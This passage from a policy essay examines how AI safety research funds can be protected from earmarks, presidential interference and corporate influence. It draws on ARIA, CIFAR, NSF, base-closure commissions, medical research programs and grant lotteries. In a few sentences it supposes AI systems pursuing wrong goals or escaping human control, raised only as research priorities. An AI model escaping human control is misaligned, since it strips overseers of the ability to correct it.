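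The money went to the software tools instead. ARIA later dropped the second phase of the trials as well and turned the rest of the program toward cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the program also changed direction because countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to prove that software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The projects' targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

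The cancellation was probably right. AI models have since improved greatly, so an £18 million effort to build specialized ones might have been obsolete before it finished. NSF program staff would have found it harder to abandon a published competition in a single conversation. ARIA also let the existing trial projects run to their planned end, which is much gentler than terminating active grants.

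But a few people moved nearly a third of the budget, and the teams that had spent three and a half months developing proposals for the award had no say. The program's subject has also shifted. Proving that a firewall has no flaws protects the public from attackers who use AI, but it is less directly about preventing an AI system from pursuing the wrong goals. Parliament had not given ARIA the £59 million specifically for alignment, so Ammann and ARIA's leaders could make the change on their own judgment. If it had, some MPs might reasonably have asked whether ARIA was still spending the money on alignment.

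### ARIA and Anthropic

ARIA's independence from ministers didn't protect it from a corporate conflict of interest. In the summer of 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a job at Anthropic and planned to keep both roles. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of this on July 31 and agreed to let Clifford stay if he withdrew from decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

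The job became public on September 2. Two days later, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned on September 6 but stayed until November 6 for a handover. During that period, ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the rules.

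There is no evidence that Clifford steered any money to Anthropic. But the officials' first solution was weak, because ARIA funds so much AI research that its chair would constantly have had to leave the room. MPs had no vote on the matter and couldn't have cut any grant. Their main means of influence was publicity, which seems to have worked within days.

Politicians also press ARIA about where the benefits of its research go. After pressure from the House of Lords over the agency's American investment partnerships, its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, replied in September that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility" (Times Higher Education, *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships*, 2026). Fisher was free to disagree because neither house can direct ARIA's spending.

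### Canada's use of an outside institute

Canada puts an outside organization between ministers and researchers. The federal government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit research organization, runs the institute's grants for projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council, a government agency, handles work that the government wants done. Ministers decide how much to give CIFAR and for what broad purpose, and CIFAR organizes the competition for grants. CIFAR and the Canadian institute also fund the Alignment Project.

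A minister who wanted to favor one laboratory would have to persuade CIFAR, which has its own staff and reputation. The minister could still decline to renew CIFAR's funding, so the arrangement protects individual grants better than it protects the program.

### What would work in the United States

Britain's main defense against earmarks wouldn't work in the United States, because it depends on the rule that only ministers can propose spending, and the US Constitution gives Congress control of federal money. Congress could copy the Haldane clause into NSF's founding law, but a later appropriations act could still direct money to a particular university, because a new statute overrides an old one. The clause would also do little to restrain the president, since its wording allows politicians to decide after seeing the reviews.

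Congress would be unwise to copy Parliament's weak control over spending. In 2026, Congress stopped OMB's grant rule by adding a paragraph to a spending bill. British MPs couldn't have done that against the government's wishes. If Congress gave up this power to get rid of earmarks, an AI safety fund would depend entirely on White House restraint.

ARIA's statute is a more useful model for Congress, which could list the few grounds on which political appointees may intervene in an award, such as national security. British ministers judge for themselves what national security requires, so Congress would need to define the term. Otherwise, an administration could describe almost any AI project as a security matter. American courts might object to some limits on the president's control of executive agencies.

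The United States would find it harder to copy ARIA's freedom to change direction. ARIA could move £18 million with a phone call because no spending law specified its plan. American appropriators who worry that an agency will ignore them tend to add more detail, and a program line for "machine learning for safeguarded AI" might have kept funding work that the program's own director no longer believed in. Congress could avoid this by setting aside money for AI safety research in general and letting the agency choose the methods.

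An agency could use an intermediary like CIFAR, and AI Forge already uses a nonprofit to administer its awards. But if legislators named the intermediary in a spending bill, that would itself be an earmark, so the agency would have to choose the intermediary through a competition.

AISI's procedures are the easiest part to copy. NSF could accept short applications first, offer coaching to the shortlist and keep the coaches off the final panel without a new law. Opening the competition to applicants worldwide would be harder politically. The Alignment Project's first 60 grants went to eight countries, and a member of Congress who had given up the chance to fund a laboratory at home might be reluctant to defend a grant to one in Oxford.

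## Rules that keep politicians from choosing recipients

Britain relies largely on custom to keep ministers out of decisions about individual grants. The United States has tried written rules instead, some aimed at Congress and others at the president, but few have restrained both.

### A legal duty to compete

In 1988 Congress barred the Defense Department from giving a university a research grant, or money for a research building, without a competition. The rule is still in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress can override an old law with a new one, so it tried to make overriding this one embarrassing. Since 1989, a law that gives defense research money to a particular university has had to cite the rule, state that it supersedes it, name the university and state that the award contravenes the rule. The department must then notify Congress and wait 180 days before making the award.

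Appropriators took about a year to get around this rule. In November 1990, Congress directed $8.9 million to the University of Utah and $6 million to the University of Hawaii at Manoa, in a passage that contained all the required admissions and canceled the waiting period. A general provision also waived the rule for every university project in the research part of the act, including $10 million for a building at Drake University's pharmacy college. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, complained that Congress had waived its own law for about $100 million in earmarks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Funds for Pet Projects Flout Federal Law*.

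The rule's other safeguards did little. GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1994) found that the department had never had to wait the 180 days before a noncompetitive award, and that it had not sent Congress the required reports on such awards for 1992 and 1993. Congress ended the reporting requirement in 1996. AIP reported that academic earmarks from all agencies rose from $10.7 million in 1980 to $708 million in 1992. Defense and energy officials told a House committee that they opposed earmarks but tried to follow "congressional intent", according to AIP's *Brown Continues Series of Hearings on Earmarking* (1994).

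A similar rule would still be worth including in the law that creates an AI safety fund, because it has almost no drawbacks and makes legislators put their earmarks in the text of an act, where other members can see them. The rule wouldn't restrain a president, who could hold a competition and have a political appointee choose the winner.

### Money for several years

When a fund needs a new appropriation every year, legislators have an annual chance to ask for a favor. Congress can reduce those chances by providing several years' money at once or by approving it early. Starting in the 1970s, Congress approved money for public broadcasting two years ahead to make it harder for politicians to punish a station for a program they disliked.

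This worked for about half a century. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress canceled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation that distributed the money began to close down. Such a cancellation is easier to pass than the funding itself, because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes.

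Providing money up front also doesn't determine how the executive branch uses it. Widder notes that the semiconductor industry got its subsidies written into the CHIPS and Science Act, while NSF got mostly authorizations. But in 2025 the Trump administration renegotiated the chipmaker Intel's award, turning grants into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

### Boards and the power to fire them

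In April 2026, the White House dismissed every member of the National Science Board by email without giving a reason, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The members' staggered terms didn't protect them because the law set the length of those terms but didn't limit a president's grounds for removing them.

Congress has given other boards more protection. A 1914 law let presidents fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit the administration's priorities. Members of at least eight agencies sued over their removals, according to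 the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down FTC commissioners' protection from being fired without cause and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to fire the officials who use it. Otherwise, the majority argued, voters wouldn't know whom to blame when those officials did badly.

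Chief Justice John Roberts also argued that independence often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress and does not free it from politics. That is a real concern for research funding, since a board that no longer feared the White House would still depend on the appropriators who write earmarks.

The decision doesn't apply to a body that exercises no executive power. Roberts mentioned several organizations that Congress has chartered, including Georgetown University and a society of florists. The Court also left the Federal Reserve, the central bank, out of its ruling. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it held that the president has limited power to remove the Fed's governors, partly because of a "long tradition" of independent monetary policy, HR Dive reported. NSF was founded in 1950 and has no comparable tradition.

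It is unclear whether awarding grants counts as executive power. Unlike the FTC, a research board doesn't write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies. But it carries out a law when it commits federal money under an act of Congress, and that is roughly what the Court means by executive power. Congress can probably still protect people who only advise on grants, such as merit reviewers, but perhaps not the officials who approve the grants. Protecting advisers is of limited use while the August 2025 order lets appointees ignore their advice.

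The Senate can still refuse to confirm a president's nominee for director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), but Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* that the White House might run the agency whatever the Senate decided. The nominee, Jim O'Neill, would be NSF's first leader from outside science and engineering.

### An outside nonprofit

A president can't fire the employees of a private organization. AI Forge already has a nonprofit administrator, though a separate council picks the winners. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds comparisons of medical treatments, is much more independent. Congress created it in 2010 as a nonprofit outside the government, with a trust fund financed partly by a fee on health insurance. The head of GAO, Congress's auditor, appoints most of the board, and PCORI chooses its own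 grants.

After *Slaughter*, someone could challenge this arrangement by arguing that PCORI exercises executive power and that an official who works for Congress therefore can't appoint its board, though it's unclear how a court would rule.

Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration picked to run a national semiconductor research center, had much weaker protection because it depended on an agreement with one department, Commerce, which had promised it up to $7.4 billion. In August 2025 the department, under new leaders, declared the agreement invalid and took the money back, without having to reject any particular project. PCORI is harder to close this way because its money comes from a trust fund established by law.

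Private administrators are also harder for the public to watch. Federal freedom of information law generally doesn't cover them, so Congress would have to require them to publish their awards, reviews and conflicts of interest.

### A list that Congress can't edit

By the 1980s most members of Congress agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but each wanted to keep the ones at home. In 1988 Congress gave the problem to a commission. In the version it used from 1991 onward:

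1. The Pentagon proposes a list of closures, using published criteria.
2. An independent commission holds hearings and can change the list where the Pentagon departed from the criteria.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and can send it back once for changes.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the whole list within 45 days.

A legislator can't save one military base from closure without voting to save every base on the list. Congress approved five rounds of closures between 1988 and 2005 and never blocked a list. Those rounds closed more than 350 installations. In 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list.

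Towns and their legislators could still lobby the commission. In 2005 it spared Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota after Senator John Thune and others campaigned to keep it open. The commission may have been right, since it found that closing the base would save very little. The bigger weakness is that Congress has to agree to each round in advance, and it has refused every request for one since 2005.

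Grants also pose a different political problem, because members want credit for them, whereas the commission let members avoid blame for a painful decision. A similar commission for grants would have a reason to include something for a majority of districts if Congress had to approve each list. It wouldn't need to win votes this way if the list took effect unless Congress rejected it. Even then, the process would be too slow for hundreds of small AI projects a year, though it might suit a once-a-decade decision, such as where to put three national centers for testing AI systems.

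### Letting Congress choose only the subject

The Defense Department's Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs are the best American example of splitting the funding decision. They began in 1992, when breast cancer campaigners asked Congress for more research money. Budget rules made it hard to move money from defense to civilian health agencies, so Congress put $210 million for breast cancer research in the Army's budget.

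Each year Congress names the diseases and sets the amount for each. Panels of scientists and patients then judge the proposals on scientific merit. A second panel, which also includes patients, compares the best proposals and recommends a set that fits the program's goals. Legislators can take credit with patients for securing $130 million for a disease without choosing which laboratories receive it.

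The method has lasted for more than 30 years, but it encourages legislators to keep adding subjects. It started with one disease and had grown to about 35 programs by 2024, with a budget of $1.5 billion. Patient groups lobby for their own disease, and a rare disease with good lobbyists can do better than a common one without them. Senator John McCain argued that much of the work had nothing to do with the military, but in 2016 the Senate voted by about two to one to protect the programs.

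The programs are also easy to cut. The full-year continuing resolution for 2025 reduced them to $650 million, and several diseases lost all their funding. An AI safety fund with separate amounts for interpretability, control and testing could be just as easy to cut. A single amount for "AI safety research" would give lobbyists fewer allocations to compete for.

### Lotteries above a quality bar

Since review panels are poor at ranking good proposals, a funder can set a minimum quality standard and draw the winners at random from the proposals that meet it. If the funder runs the draw honestly, a politician who wants to help one university can't influence it.

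The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has been testing a partial lottery for small grants since 2022. Its fellows assess each application, and the Academy draws recipients at random from the roughly 60 percent that pass. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). If the number of grants stayed the same, each applicant's chance of receiving one fell by nearly half.

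Researchers of Asian heritage received 17 percent of awards under the lottery, up from 11 percent before. Their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 percent, so most of the change seems to come from who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, an academy employee, found a similar pattern when they studied how the lottery had changed who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the research.

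The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany funded some projects chosen by a jury and others drawn by lot from the jury's shortlist. The two groups had very similar publications, patents and later funding, according to DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions judge research. This is some evidence that a lottery among good proposals doesn't lower the quality of funded research, but it doesn't support a lottery among all proposals, because the jury had already removed the weaker ones.

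A lottery can also show whether grants do any good. In most programs, the winners differ from the losers before they get any money, so comparing their later work doesn't isolate the effect of the grant. New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen some winners by lottery since 2013. This allowed Barnett, Blakely and colleagues to run a randomized trial, reported in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, that followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A sample that small can reveal only large effects, but an AI safety fund that awarded 200 grants a year by lottery would soon have a much larger one.

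Austria's 1000 Ideas program, which funds risky research, also hides applicants' names. The country's science fund screens the proposals, an international jury picks those worth funding, and a lottery helps decide among them, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*. Anonymity makes it harder for a reviewer to favor a well-connected applicant, although in a small field reviewers may guess who wrote a proposal.

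Some funders have tried holding the lottery before the review instead. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimated that this order cut costs by 68 percent compared with conventional review, and projects led by women received more of the funding. Holding the lottery first would be less useful against political pressure, because people still make the final choice.

Under a lottery, politicians can still change the eligibility rules before the draw or cancel a grant after it. A lottery can also produce a poor mix of projects, such as nine on interpretability and none on control. The fund could hold a separate draw for each subject, but then someone has to decide how many grants each subject gets.

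### Publishing who contacted the agency

Congress discloses earmark requests, but politicians' calls and letters to grant officials usually stay private. A disclosure rule would require officials to log any contact from a politician about a particular applicant and publish the log.

Presidents have tried limited versions of such rules. In 2008 George W. Bush ordered agencies to disregard legislators' views on funding an earmark unless the legislators put those views in writing, and to post the letters online within 30 days. But an agency head could keep a letter confidential, and the order had no penalties. In 2009 the Obama administration restricted conversations with lobbyists about particular stimulus projects. It later extended the limits to others outside the federal government while an agency was judging applications. Those rules did little to restrict members of Congress. Journalists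 later used freedom of information requests to find letters from members who had voted against the stimulus and then asked agencies to fund projects at home.

Publicity can discourage earmarking, at least for a while. AIP reported that in 1993, after investigating academic earmarks, Representative George Brown said some appropriators had promised to leave them out of the next year's bills. But by 2000 academic earmarks had passed $1 billion.

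A log of requests should cover the White House and political appointees as well as Congress. It would work best if officials had to publish it before making the awards, so that rivals could object in time. Someone who wants to hide a request can still ask a mutual friend to pass it on.

### Four designs for a $200 million fund

Suppose Congress creates an AI safety fund with $200 million a year. The average grant is $1 million over three years, so the fund makes 200 awards a year and eventually has 600 projects running. Congress considers four designs:

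- **NSF-style panels.** The money is part of NSF's research account. Outside reviewers advise, and NSF staff choose.
- **DARPA-style managers.** Ten program managers each have $20 million a year and choose projects personally.
- **A nonprofit administrator.** A private institute with its own board and expert panels has a five-year agreement with the government.
- **A congressional subject line.** Each year's appropriations act gives $80 million to interpretability, $60 million to control and $60 million to testing. Panels at a federal agency recommend the grants.

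A senator wants $20 million for a center at Prairie State University, the invented university with a laboratory for testing AI in farm machinery. NSF's staff can cite the reviewers' scores and refuse, though the senator may then get an earmark from another account. A DARPA-style manager has no reviewers' scores to cite, and the manager's boss may want to please an appropriator. The nonprofit can refuse more easily, but it may need the senator's vote when its agreement ends. A budget line that names a subject is the easiest to exploit, because the senator can ask colleagues for "$20,000,000 for testing AI in agricultural machinery" and Prairie State will have few competitors.

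If the president wants to cut off a group whose research embarrassed the administration, an appointee can block the group's next grant or cancel its current one under both the NSF design and the subject line. NSF froze or canceled more than 1,500 grants in 2025 (Harvey, 2026, *Trump eliminates NSF advisory board*). DARPA-style projects are even more exposed, because a manager can decline to fund the next phase. Nobody in the White House can directly cancel a grant made by the nonprofit. The president would have to threaten the whole agreement, and the nonprofit's board might give up that one project to protect the other 599.

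An AI company might want the fund to pay for secure sandboxes, which it could use in its products, instead of tests for deception, which might delay them. At NSF, it could try to influence the call for proposals, but good conflict-of-interest rules would keep its staff off the review panels. In a DARPA-style program, it would need to persuade only one or two managers, who may have worked in the industry and hope to return. It could offer the nonprofit a donation. If Congress set the amount for each subject, the company could lobby it to move $30 million from testing to control, though rivals would notice this more easily because the amounts would be in a public bill.

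Finally, Congress could provide no money for a year. The effect would depend mostly on how the fund pays its grantees. If it sets aside the full $1 million when it signs each grant, the 400 projects from the two previous years can continue and only the 200 new awards are lost. If it instead pays a third of each grant every year, all 600 projects stop. The drawback of setting aside the full amount is that the fund can start only 200 projects in its first year instead of 600.

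NSF uses both methods. DARPA usually funds work in stages, so its projects would be more likely to stop. The nonprofit could survive if Congress had given it all five years' money at the start, but not if it depended on yearly payments. Congress has to include the subject line in every year's act, although grants already made under it would be safe if the agency had paid for them in full.

| | NSF-style panels | DARPA-style managers | Nonprofit | Subject line with panels |
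|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator wants a center | Fairly strong | Weak | Strong until renewal | Weak if subjects are narrow |
| President wants a grantee cut | Weak | Very weak | Fairly strong, unless the president threatens all the money | Weak |
| Company wants its agenda funded | Fairly strong | Weak | Depends on donation rules | Moderate, and visible |
| Money lapses for a year | Fairly strong if paid in full | Weak | Strong with five years' money, otherwise weak | Fairly strong if paid in full |
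| Rough time from call to award | 9 to 12 months | 3 to 6 months | 4 to 8 months, after a year to set up | 9 to 12 months, after Congress acts |
| Accountability | Clear rules, but many people share the decision | One named person | Weak unless Congress requires disclosure | Congress answers for subjects, the agency for grants |

The times and ratings are rough judgments, and good staff could make a weak design work. But DARPA-style management is weak against all four attacks. Because one person can decide, it is fast but also vulnerable to pressure from senators, presidents and companies. It may still be worth using for a small share of the money, such as $20 million for urgent work.

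The nonprofit is the safest design if Congress gives it several years' funding by law. Otherwise, the NSF design is probably safer, and Congress could strengthen it with features of the other designs. The appropriations act could contain one broad line for AI safety research, available for several years, and require NSF to pay grants in full. If review panels then approved 400 proposals and NSF publicly drew 200 of them by lot, an appointee could still remove a winner, but would have to defend the decision openly because everyone would know that the project had passed review and won the draw.

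### The democratic objection

All these rules take decisions away from elected officials. President Harry Truman vetoed the first bill to create NSF in 1947 because it would have put a part-time board of private citizens in charge and let them choose the director. Truman wrote that this showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". The version that became law in 1950 let the president appoint the director.

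Legislators have made the same argument for themselves. When Senator John Danforth tried to stop a group of university earmarks in 1986, Senator Lowell Weicker replied that if senators couldn't argue for their states, "there is not much point in having an appropriations committee". Danforth lost 56 to 42, according to Reason's *Political Science*. In a similar House debate, Representative Tom Bevill said, "Let us let the Congress handle a little of the money."

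The objection is strongest when experts choose the goals as well as the projects. Computer scientists have no special authority to decide whether the government should worry more about AI systems that escape human control or about those that treat job applicants unfairly, because that is partly a question of values.

The democratic argument for political control is weaker for individual grants. Elected politicians would still set the fund's budget, subject and rules, and could abolish it. Voters can judge those decisions, but they can't follow 200 technical awards a year. Earmarks aren't especially democratic either. Brown complained that the practice "denies nine-tenths of the Members of this body any role", because a few appropriators control it. Voters also can't judge a president's decision to cancel a grant if it is made in secret.

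Congress can't keep value judgments entirely out of award decisions. If it funds "AI safety research" and lets a panel choose the projects, the panel's choices among many good proposals will partly determine what the government means by safety. The military's medical research programs address a similar problem by giving patients a vote on review panels. An AI safety fund could give votes to people the systems would affect, such as nurses, power grid operators and teachers, and leave technical scoring to specialists.
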